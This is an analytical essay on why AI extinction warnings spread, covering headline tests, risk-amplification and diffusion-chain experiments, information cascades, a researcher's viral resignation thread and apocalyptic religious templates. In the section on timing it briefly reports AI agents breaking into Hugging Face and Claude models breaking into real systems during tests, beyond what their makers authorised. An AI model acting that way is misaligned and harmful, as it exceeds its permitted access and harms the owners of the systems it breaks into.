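Headline tests can't detect the loss of readers. Upworthy measured the share of people who clicked on a headline after seeing it, so a reader who got fed up and never came back would not count against any one headline. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a site makes all its headlines gloomier, which raises clicks per visit by 7% but reduces visits by 10%. The site's total clicks would fall by about 4%, even though the gloomier headlines would have won every test.

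News avoidance shrinks the audience for all distressing news, including AI doom, but there is little reason to think it affects AI doom especially. The reasons Singh reports for avoiding news include war and politics but not AI.

### Ten small advantages in a row

A 2.3% gain in click rate per word seems too small to explain why a story becomes popular, but the usual reply is that small gains compound. For example, an editor might add the words "alarming", "dangerous" and "failed" to the headline "Researchers publish results of a safety test on new AI model". If each word raises the click rate by 2.3%, the three together multiply it by 1.023³, or about 1.07, a gain of 7%.

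Now suppose the article has to get through ten selections in a row. An editor features it, a reader clicks and shares it, an algorithm promotes the share, another outlet picks it up, and so on. If the darker wording multiplied its reach by 1.07 each time, the darker version would end up with 1.07¹⁰, or about two, times the audience, even though each selection favored it only slightly.

This is an illustration of how compounding works, not an estimate. It assumes that a third negative word adds as much as the first and that people who read about AI respond as Upworthy's visitors did a decade ago. It also applies a figure for clicks to sharing and ranking, which researchers have measured in other units and sometimes found to go the other way. It assumes that the gains multiply, but they would stop doing so once the article had reached most of the people interested in AI. It also assumes that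 competing outlets don't change their headlines. If every outlet added three negative words, none would gain an advantage over the others.

Whether the effect is positive or negative matters even more than its size. If the darker headline contained one standard deviation more fear words, and each of the ten selections cut the article's reach by 0.7%, the drop Robertson and colleagues found for fear, the article would lose about 7% of its audience instead of doubling it.

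Compounding of this sort couldn't explain the biggest differences in reach either. Coxon's resignation post got roughly a hundred times as many views as Sharma's. At 7% a time, it would take 68 selections in a row to produce that gap. Since both posts were alarming, it also isn't obvious why negativity would have favoured one over the other.

### Doom against hope

A trial with headlines about AI would settle whether bad news about AI gets more clicks. An outlet would show some visitors a headline saying AI may end humanity, show others one saying AI cures a disease, and count how many people opened each story. None of the studies above did this. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, but they assigned the headlines, so their experiments can't show which ones people would have picked.

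A good version of the trial would include a third group of stories, about AI taking jobs or spreading lies. These are also bad news, so a general taste for bad news would help them as much as it helps extinction stories. If extinction stories did better than hopeful ones but no better than stories about layoffs, negativity could explain why so much AI news is grim, but not why anyone chooses to read about the end of the world in particular.

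## How warnings change and spread from person to person

Upworthy's visitors all saw a headline as an editor had written it. But someone who reads an article about AI and brings it up at dinner will leave most of it out, get some of it wrong and add an opinion, and the other guests may repeat that version to people who never saw the article. After a few retellings, the warning could be more or less frightening than the original. People may also come to believe the warning without hearing the argument for it, because so many others seem to believe it.

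### Amplification and dread

In the 1980s, risk researchers tried to explain why hazards that experts considered minor sometimes caused a public outcry. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) compared society to a stereo receiver. News of a hazard passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station drops part of the message and strengthens or weakens the rest before passing it on.

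Kasperson and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought in stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Social forces can also reduce concern about a risk. The researchers listed smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious dangers that drew little public interest.

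They also noted that people are more likely to believe a factual statement when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. A prestigious source, they added, can make up for a weak message, at least for a while. AI doom narratives have had both advantages. People at several companies have given much the same warning, and Hinton has a Nobel prize.

The framework describes how alarm about a risk grows, but it is less useful for judging whether the alarm is excessive. Kasperson and colleagues started from cases in which the public reacted more strongly than experts thought the danger deserved, yet they denied that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) report in *Media amplification under the floodlight* that other researchers have complained that the framework lacks plain criteria for telling when amplification has happened. Judging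 the public's reaction to AI extinction is especially difficult because experts such as Hubinger and Ng don't agree on an assessment to compare it with.

Bryce and colleagues studied 271,854 American news articles about risk published from 2000 to 2021 and found that heavy coverage of Covid-19 reduced coverage of other risks. A doom narrative could therefore lose much of its audience during a pandemic or a war, even if AI had become no safer.

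People may amplify warnings about some hazards more than others. A dread risk is a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, such as a nuclear accident or a terrorist attack. Food additives and chlorinated water arouse much less dread. People demand stricter regulation of dreaded hazards than of others with the same death toll, according to *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018). Extinction caused by an AI that nobody could switch off would have all four features, so if dread helps warnings spread, it should help spread warnings about AI extinction.

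### What survives ten retellings

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment on how retelling changes a warning. In a diffusion chain, each person passes a message to the next while researchers record how it changes. The messages were about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial and which almost none of the participants had heard of.

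In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, all from the first page of Google's results. They then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers transcribed the conversations and identified 61 separate pieces of information in them.

Most of the information soon disappeared. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. Two pieces that people added along the way also survived. The chains also came to focus on different topics, with one focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

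Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. At those rates, an evenly balanced message would be just over two-thirds negative by the tenth speaker.

Most participants made the message more alarming, which looks like a general taste for bad news, but some made it more reassuring. Those who considered triclosan more dangerous were more likely to cut the positive statements. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers asked for these opinions after the conversations, so the conversations could have shaped them.

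A later experiment avoided that problem. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) asked participants how concerned they were about triclosan before giving them articles about it, then had each of them write a message informing someone else. Those who were more concerned at the start wrote more negative messages, with a similar correlation of 0.29.

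Listeners in turn moved towards what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the change with a simple equation:

new view = old view + *s* × (message − old view)

In the model, a view runs from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A message is scored on the same scale by dividing its negative statements by the total of its positive and negative ones. The listener's openness to influence, *s*, is estimated at 0.45. Someone with a view of 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.58. That person then passes on a message slightly closer to their own view than the one they heard, and the next listener does the same.

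In the researchers' computer simulations, this process exaggerated whatever a group already thought, so a neutral message became alarming in worried groups and reassuring in unworried ones. After enough retellings, even a message that originally contradicted a group's prejudice could end up strengthening it. The real participants started out fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, at about 0.65 on average, which may be why their messages became more alarming.

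If warnings about AI change in the same way, a balanced article would become gloomier as AI safety researchers retold it and more cheerful as AI investors did, without either group learning anything new. Retelling would then help a doom narrative only among people already inclined to believe it, while others would turn it into a story about the cranks who believe it.

Popovic and colleagues also tested whether stress makes people more alarmist. Half of their 141 participants had just given a speech and done mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Reading the articles raised this group's concern by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 points in the unstressed group, and the stressed group wrote messages that were less negative. But participants who said they felt more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. It is therefore hard to say whether an anxious public would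 spread more doom narratives or fewer.

Whether their figures show amplification depends on how researchers count the statements. Negative statements rose from 36% of all statements in the articles to 43% in the unstressed group's messages. Positive statements also rose, from 9% to 13%, because people mostly left out the neutral ones. As a share of positive and negative statements only, the measure in the equation above, negative statements fell slightly, from 80% to 77%.

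### Nuclear power and food additives

Jagiello and Hills tested whether dread makes a message turn negative faster. They had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains. Seven chains were about food additives, and seven were about nuclear energy, which participants dreaded more. The first person in each chain read four articles that gave a balanced account of the topic.

Of the positive and negative statements that participants wrote about nuclear energy, 74% were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative as they passed from person to person, but those about food additives did not. Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded topics turn negative faster. But when they compared the two trends, the difference was not significant. Their data support the weaker conclusion that people wrote more negatively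 about nuclear energy overall.

Even that may not be due to dread. As Jagiello and Hills acknowledge, the two topics differ in many other ways, and people had been discussing both for years before the experiment. For example, nuclear energy has had disasters such as Chernobyl and Fukushima, while food additives have had no equivalent. Participants' ratings of the danger also rose by roughly 13 points out of 100 for both topics, so dread seems to have affected what people wrote more than how much they changed their minds.

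At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. In the other, they also read the original articles. Reading the articles improved accuracy. Only 20% of the sixth person's statements were distorted in that branch, compared with 61% in the other. But it did not restore the original balance. In the nuclear energy chains, the sixth person's message was more negative than the first person's in both branches, and the branches did not differ significantly. With just seven chains per topic, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

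This suggests that correcting the facts about AI might not change the tone of what people pass on. Someone who had heard from friends that AI would kill everyone could read a balanced report, describe it accurately and still repeat mostly the frightening parts. Prior knowledge did help a little, as participants who knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages and changed their minds less. This may not hold for AI, because the Americans who told YouGov they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than the average adult.

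Other experiments found that reassurance can spread faster than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants in a game sent their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals without knowing whether a disaster was about to strike. The safe signals spread faster even when the disaster was coming and one participant was in a position to warn the others. A related study, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. People can't practise for human extinction, but they might learn in a similar way from smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

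No experiment has yet passed an AI doom narrative down a chain of people, and chains are a poor model of X, where anyone can repost a warning word for word. But even a single retelling can distort a warning when people quote, summarise or translate it. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, a report by a Turkish broadcaster, softened this to "within 10 years", which is several years later. The newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated the whole thread, including a passage in which Coxon says he is optimistic about the potential for coordination, but made the warning more sensational with a headline calling the thread a blood-curdling confession.

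### Copying a crowd

Distortion changes what a warning says. A cascade changes how many people accept it, and can do so even if every copy is perfect.

Patients waiting for a transplant sometimes refuse a good kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue refused it, and they assume those patients knew something they don't. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of how people learn from one another's choices. The basic theory comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In an information cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices because these outweigh their own private information, and each of them may be acting sensibly.

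Suppose people in a queue decide one after another whether to endorse a warning, which is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. They can see whether the people ahead endorsed the warning, but not their hints. Everyone wants to be right, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first person follows her hint, so the second can work out from her choice what it was. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. So after the first person endorses the warning, the chance that the second does too is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8 if the warning is true and 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7 if it is false.

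Suppose the first two people both endorse the warning, but the third has a hint that it is false. The chance of this is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192 if the warning is true, and 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168 if it is false. The warning is therefore still slightly more likely to be true than false (about 53%), so she ignores her hint and endorses it. She would also have endorsed it with a favourable hint, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. A million people could therefore endorse the warning based only on the first two people's choices, one of which may have been a coin toss.

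If the warning is false, the first two people both endorse it with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and both reject it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Otherwise they split, their hints cancel out, and the next two people start over. Eventually a pair agrees and everyone after them follows. The chance that they all endorse the false warning is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. By the same reasoning, a true warning ends in mass rejection about 37% of the time.

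Someone who ignored the queue and followed a private hint would be right 60% of the time. Seeing what a huge crowd had done would raise that to only 63%, because the crowd's choices reveal little of the information its members have. If the first hundred people had shown one another their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

The order in which people speak can therefore decide the result. If the first two hints are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone endorses the warning, but the same four hints in the opposite order make everyone reject it. If the first speaker is even slightly better informed than the others, the second copies her, and the whole crowd relies on a single hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from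 simply following their seniors.

Such cascades are also fragile. People in them know that the evidence behind the crowd's choice is thin, so a small piece of public news can make them reconsider. If the alarm about AI were an information cascade, one credible reassurance might end much of it.

The model leaves out a lot. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that when participants in experiments depart from the model, they often rely on their own information instead of copying, which gives useful information to those who come after them. It also explains that wrong cascades don't form if there is no limit to how strong a private hint can be, because eventually someone has evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd. People can also say more than yes or no. A repost shows little about why someone endorsed a warning, but Hubinger's estimate of over 10% shows how worried he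 is, and an argument gives others reasoning they can check.

### Hearing it everywhere

Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible, is less flattering to the people involved. It is named after the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example.

Lichtenberg presents the information cascade as a formal version of the availability cascade, but the two work differently. In the queue, the third person still has her contrary hint and could share it if asked, and people count each endorsement only for what it reveals. In an availability cascade, repetition changes how plausible the claim itself seems, and someone may treat ten versions of one story as ten pieces of evidence.

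How long the alarm lasts should depend on which kind of cascade is spreading it. An information cascade can collapse when good evidence appears, but an availability cascade may survive a rebuttal, because the rebuttal repeats the claim. It may fade only when people stop talking about the subject. The ten-point fall in concern about extinction between 2023 and 2024 would fit a fading availability cascade, but also many other explanations.

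### Three resignations

Coxon's resignation seems to fit the cascade theory well, because other researchers had recently resigned with their own warnings and attracted far less attention. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's about 1 million, and Coxon's over 100 million. He suggests that trivial factors, such as the timing of an algorithm, can push an early post past some threshold of visibility, so that it shifts opinion when a substantively identical post did not.

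Fortune says that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article and that an editor checked it, so the view counts are worth checking against other sources. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports more than 115 million views for Coxon's post. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), on a personal blog, reports 169 million by September 13 for a thread of seven posts, 28 times Leike's count. That implies about 6 million views for Leike, in line with Lichtenberg's number. If the 169 million adds together the views of all seven posts, someone who read the whole thread would be counted seven times.

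Sharma's figure is the least certain because it covers only the first 48 hours and comes only from Lichtenberg. But Lichtenberg's article appeared less than two days after Coxon posted, so the two figures behind the hundredfold gap cover similar periods. The gap is also too large for a modest error to matter.

A view records that a post appeared on a screen, and the same person can generate several. Lichtenberg is therefore wrong to write that "over 100 million accounts on X" are telling us that warnings of extinction have become politically acceptable. He treats each view as a separate account and assumes that the person behind it agrees. If users reposted Coxon at the rate they reposted Sharma, 100 million views would come with only about 500,000 reposts.

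The posts also differed. The line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike is about a company's priorities and doesn't mention anyone dying. Coxon accused two companies of gambling with everyone's lives and gave a date by which they might lose. He had also left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. These differences gave readers reasons, good or bad, to pay more attention to him than to Leike.

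### Why Coxon's post and not Sharma's

Coxon also had unusually strong support from colleagues. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon posted in the evening and the article appeared at about half past midnight San Francisco time, so Hubinger must have replied within hours, probably before the post got most of its views. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

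These endorsements could have started a cascade among the public. Hubinger is the sort of better-informed person whom everyone copies in the model, and if people did copy him, their agreement added little evidence beyond his own opinion. But the endorsers themselves were probably not copying Coxon, because they worked at the companies he was describing and had information of their own. Three of the four worked at Anthropic, so their information was not fully independent, but their endorsements were still stronger evidence than copied opinions would have been.

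The willingness to speak may also have spread among insiders. Soares and Coxon both say that insiders had been hiding their fears. If one person's resignation makes it easier for the next to admit being worried, the public learns what insiders already thought, whereas in an information cascade private opinions stay hidden. This process was under way before Coxon resigned. In July, an open letter urged the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

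Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates, and other polls found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area. People who were already angry with AI companies may have welcomed an insider who called them reckless. This plausibly explains why so many people were receptive, but not why people angry about electricity bills responded to a post about extinction. The timing isn't a perfect fit either, since Sharma's post appeared in the middle of the first three months of 2026, when local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, together worth about $130 billion.

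The summer's incidents fit the timing better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, five months after Sharma resigned, and Coxon's thread mentions the attack as a warning shot. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Readers had to take much of Sharma's warning that the world was in peril on trust, but by September they had seen AI agents act in ways their makers had not authorised. One example is not enough to establish whether attention to doom narratives generally rises after such incidents.

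A cascade could have worked alongside any of these causes. Bill Ackman, a billionaire investor, quoted Coxon's post and called it worrying, and TRT Haber names Andrew Yang, Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball among others who commented on it. Each could have brought it to a new audience. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", which gave newspapers another reason to cover it. All of this could have happened without anyone organising it, though some people claim the wave was organised. But we can't tell from view counts or famous supporters whether people set aside their own information, as an information cascade requires, or whether repetition changed their minds.

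The best evidence that chance or copying played a part may be the gap between the two smaller posts. Leike's drew about six times as many views as Sharma's, even though by February 2026 AI systems were more capable and more people opposed data centres, which would both have favoured Sharma. Leike may have benefited from interest in Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI, and some of the gap could be due to the 48-hour limit on Sharma's count. But similar messages can also differ widely in popularity without such reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people downloaded songs in separate online markets where they could see what others had chosen. A song's popularity in one market was only a very weak guide to its popularity in another.

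## The appeal of stories about the end of the world

Luck may help decide which of several similar warnings goes viral, but it doesn't explain why so many people listen to any of them. A common explanation is that audiences already know the story. For thousands of years, prophets have announced that the world is about to end, that only a few people understand this, and that either ruin or salvation will follow. A warning about superintelligence has much the same plot, so people may listen to it without much evidence.

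### Salvation by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) writes that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three features in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Moravec and Kurzweil despair of bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They believe that technology will inevitably rescue people, and soon, by letting them upload their minds into machines. They also expect computers to resurrect the dead as simulations.

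However, these books are hopeful. Geraci coined the label "Apocalyptic AI" for people who looked forward to superintelligence, and a story in which machines simply kill everyone lacks two of his three elements. He makes a similar point about Hollywood in an extract that ThePrint published from a later book. Films that people call apocalyptic show the end of the world, but not the better world that Jewish and Christian believers expect to replace it.

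In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes extends the comparison to dangers. He defines millennialism as the expectation that the world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. In Moravec's version, a chosen few join the robots as they spread through space, while those who "dally too long on slow Earth" risk getting eaten. Hughes compares those who delay to the people left behind when the Rapture carries off the righteous.

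Hughes warns that millennialism encourages four errors: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism, and the belief that some person or group has a unique mission to save the world. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone whatever anyone does may be making two of these errors, excessive pessimism and fatalism. A company that is certain it alone can build superintelligence safely may be making the other two. But Hughes doesn't treat the resemblance to religion as a refutation of apocalyptic fears, and he points out that such fears were entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis.

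His history also weakens the claim that AI doom is popular because it resembles religion. Nearly all the religious stories end well, at least for the righteous, because the promise of something better motivates people far more than a guaranteed bad end. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, where the earth is destroyed and the gods are defeated, a new earth emerges. Stories in which everything ends became popular only in more secular times. If audiences want a story like the religious ones, they should prefer Kurzweil's promise of immortality to Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction.

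Some doom narratives do offer salvation. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium, summarises Yudkowsky's view as being that a sufficiently intelligent AI would exterminate humanity by default, but would create a permanent utopia if researchers aligned its goals with ours on the first try. That story is much closer to the Book of Revelation. But people who retell such stories may leave out the hopeful half, as Yeniçağ's headline left out Coxon's optimism about coordination.

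### How many people expect the end anyway

Many Americans expect the world to end for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed "we are living in the end times".

The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked 1,409 Americans about such beliefs in their main survey. Nearly one in three said the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The researchers deliberately recruited a mix of religious groups, including evangelicals, Muslims and Jews, so the share among all Americans could differ. They also asked how soon the end would come, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine power would, how much control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good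 or bad.

Each participant then answered questions about one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes risks ranging from supply chain collapses to nuclear war and gives unregulated AI as an example of a technological one. People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures against them, such as martial law. Those who expected a divine power to end the world were less supportive of such measures.

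These results give the template explanation some support, because people who expect the end also worry more about particular dangers. But the survey can't show which came first. Some participants may have concluded that the world was ending because they were already worried about AI or nuclear war. The link also held for global risks in general, so it doesn't explain why anyone would worry about AI more than other risks.

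Belief in a religious apocalypse might even make people less likely to believe in AI doom. An evangelical who expects God to end the world has a reason to doubt that AI will end it first. In Billet's survey, religious people thought the end was more imminent than nonreligious people did. But Democrats, who tend to be less religious than Republicans, were more likely to tell YouGov they feared that a technology would end humanity.

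The figures on end-times belief are a useful check on polls about AI. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. If a similar share of people say the world is going to end even when nobody has mentioned AI, some of Jain's respondents may have given the same answer about any danger the pollster named. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of the sample about AI and the other half about another danger, such as an engineered virus. If the answers were about the same, the AI figure would be weak evidence that people fear AI in particular.

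People also say they expect the end without behaving as if they did. In a May 2012 Ipsos poll, one in seven people around the world thought the end was near, and 8% named December 2012, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar was due to finish. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The voters in Jain's poll who thought AI extinction likely but didn't treat AI as a priority may hold a similar kind of belief. Coxon seems to be different, because he resigned before his Anthropic shares vested.

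### Why AI, and why now

If people have always had a taste for stories about the end of the world, that taste can't explain why they fear AI in 2026 but didn't in 1996. Something must have changed for different fears to become popular at different times.

Landau-Taylor argues that before the First World War, only a few intellectuals feared that technology would destroy civilisation, although industrialisation had begun about 140 years earlier. Some nineteenth-century thinkers worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. Medieval Christians had popular movements that expected the end of the world, but they expected Christ to transform it rather than technology to destroy it. Landau-Taylor finds the fear of technology everywhere right after the war. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament what would happen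 "when the next war comes, and European civilisation is wiped out".

The political scientist John Mueller reached a similar view in 1991. *Was World War I Experienced as a Premonition of Apocalypse?* (2022), a post on the blog Roads to the Great War, reproduces a passage in which he suggests that the war may be unique because it raised the prospect that the next one could destroy the world, although the blog's author disagrees. The war also drew a religious response. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe the Panacea Society, founded in the war's aftermath in 1919, whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford and waited there for Jesus to return.

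It is hard to prove that a fear was absent, and Landau-Taylor relies on examples instead of a count of newspapers or sermons. H. G. Wells had lectured on the possibility of global disaster about a decade before the war. His novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs set most of the world's capitals on fire, came out a few months before the war began. So writers already had the idea, and some readers evidently enjoyed it, but there were no opinion polls to measure whether it frightened them.

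If the dating is roughly right, a taste for apocalypse is at most half of the explanation, and the other half is whatever triggered the fear. In 1918 the fear was partly based on evidence, because people had seen new weapons kill on a huge scale and reasoned correctly that future ones would be more destructive. But the fear wasn't simply proportional to the damage. By Landau-Taylor's account, the war killed about the same share of the population as some earlier great wars. It shocked people more because many had believed that humanity was progressing beyond such things.

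The obvious trigger for public alarm about AI is ChatGPT. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* depicted a robot uprising, and researchers had predicted human-level AI before, but the alarm became widespread only after millions of people could talk to a chatbot. The alarm is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous if a harmless program that wrote good poems would also have caused it.

The choice of AI over other dangers is just as hard to explain by an appetite for doom. Landau-Taylor lists several technological disasters that never caused much public anxiety, including engineered pandemics, accidents at particle accelerators and "gray goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. He suggests that they fit less neatly into the story of an industrial civilization that destroys itself through hubris, and that the most competent activists chose other causes. He may be right about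 the activists, but the suggestion about hubris is unconvincing. Scientists who accidentally destroy the world with gray goo are at least as good an example of hubris as scientists who build a machine that outwits them. A simpler explanation is that anyone with a phone can use AI, while nobody has seen gray goo. But millions of people lived through a pandemic in 2020, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

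Geraci and Hughes also disagree about how widespread the template is. Geraci attributes Apocalyptic AI to Judaeo-Christian beliefs that are pervasive in the West. In Japan, he argues, Shinto and Buddhist ideas instead helped people to welcome robots, and Shinto priests performed rituals when new robots arrived in the early days of factory automation. Hughes calls the millennial impulse "pancultural", and his examples include Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese monk who founded a successful school of Buddhism on the idea that the world had entered a degenerate age. If Geraci is right, doom narratives should be less popular in Japan than in the United States, other things being equal. There may be no such difference if Hughes is right, and comparing countries would then be a poor test of whether the template matters.

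### The fears of the powerful

Tyler Austin Harper, a professor of environmental studies, offers an explanation that predicts when such fears should appear. In an essay quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Doomerism as reactionary elitism*, he calls extinction panics "elite panics", which powerful people create in times of uncertainty out of anxiety about keeping their privileges. He compares today's fears with those of the 1920s, when Winston Churchill, Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane warned of catastrophe. Fears at the time included machines that would enslave their makers, weapons that humanity was too foolish to leave unused, and the decline of supposedly superior races.

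The racial fears are a good reason to take Harper seriously. Many educated people thought those fears were scientific, and the fears served the interests of the people who held them. But his account is too flexible. Haldane was a socialist and Churchill was not, so it is strange to explain their shared alarm as a wish to preserve the existing order. Almost any decade could also count as a time of uncertainty and social change. Harper himself allows that the grim diagnosis of the 1920s may have proved prophetic, and asks whether it was partly self-fulfilling.

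The account only partly fits the recent history of AI. Some of the best-known warnings have come from rich and powerful people, including the heads of AI companies, but these people had little reason to fear losing their position to AI because they were building it. And if Soares and Coxon are right, many insiders hid their fears for years, which would be unlikely to create a panic.

### What films and novels do

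Fiction is the most obvious way for the apocalyptic story form to reach people who have never read the Book of Revelation. Landau-Taylor thinks people still imagine a permanently radioactive wasteland mostly because fiction keeps using the idea, long after the public stopped fearing that fallout would kill all life on Earth.

Geraci argues that science fiction has done something similar for AI. Novelists need a plot, so they look for ways superintelligence could go wrong. In one novel by Charles Stross, machines use uploaded human minds as money. Geraci thinks such books nevertheless make mind uploading familiar and comfortable, and so help spread the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil. A frightening story might therefore make readers more open to AI, contrary to what people usually assume. But his evidence is the content and reach of the stories, and he doesn't measure whether readers changed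 their minds.

A survey that found more fear of AI among fans of killer-robot films wouldn't show that the films caused it, because frightened people may choose those films. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments avoided that problem by assigning what people read, but they used news headlines. A film might have a larger effect than five headlines because it is longer and far more vivid, or a smaller one because the audience knows it is fiction. To measure a film's effect, researchers could show some people a film about a hostile AI and others one about an asteroid, then ask both groups about AI several weeks later.

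Films alone probably do little to make people worry about human extinction from AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, decades before that worry became mainstream in the United States. Perhaps the films made the idea easy to grasp once chatbots seemed to make it plausible. That would help explain why so many Americans were concerned about extinction when the news rarely mentioned it, but not why their concern fell after 2023, when the films were still well known.

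### Too much like a film

A story that people recognise from the cinema is also easy to dismiss. Ng, for example, calls extinction scenarios closer to science fiction than to science. Hughes writes that discussion of apocalyptic risks from technology "is sometimes dismissed as ungrounded millennial hysteria". He reports that Kurzweil put a joke picture of himself holding a street prophet's sign in one of his books, but that most enthusiasts for superintelligence angrily reject comparisons with religion. Their anger suggests that they don't think the resemblance helps them.

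Landau-Taylor's account of how AI doom became popular also implies that its resemblance to science fiction was a handicap, because fiction had made the idea familiar but had also led people not to believe it. He says that Yudkowsky and others added little to the old idea that superhuman machines would be dangerous, but that they supplied arguments and intellectual authority for taking it seriously as science instead of grouping it with time travel and alien invaders.

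Some scholars see the stories' resemblance to religion as a reason to doubt them. *Engineering Prophecies*, a talk by Geraci on the hopeful version of the story, says that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines" and cites the record of earlier apocalyptic visions. But those visions mostly depended on God intervening, so their failure is very weak evidence about computers.

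The resemblance itself is weak evidence too. If AI really were about to kill everyone, an accurate warning would still describe an imminent and total disaster, and a few people would still have noticed it before everyone else. A true warning would have these features as surely as a false one, so they barely help to tell the two apart.

Details that the story form supplies and the facts don't require would be more telling. Hughes mentions one that the technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed. Most predictions of electronic immortality fall within the predictor's own expected lifespan, which looks like wishful thinking. Predictions of doom often fall within the predictor's lifetime too, but few people wish to be killed by a machine. The predictors might enjoy the thought of living at the decisive moment in history, or they might have looked at how fast AI was improving. Telling which requires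 examining the reasons they give for the date.

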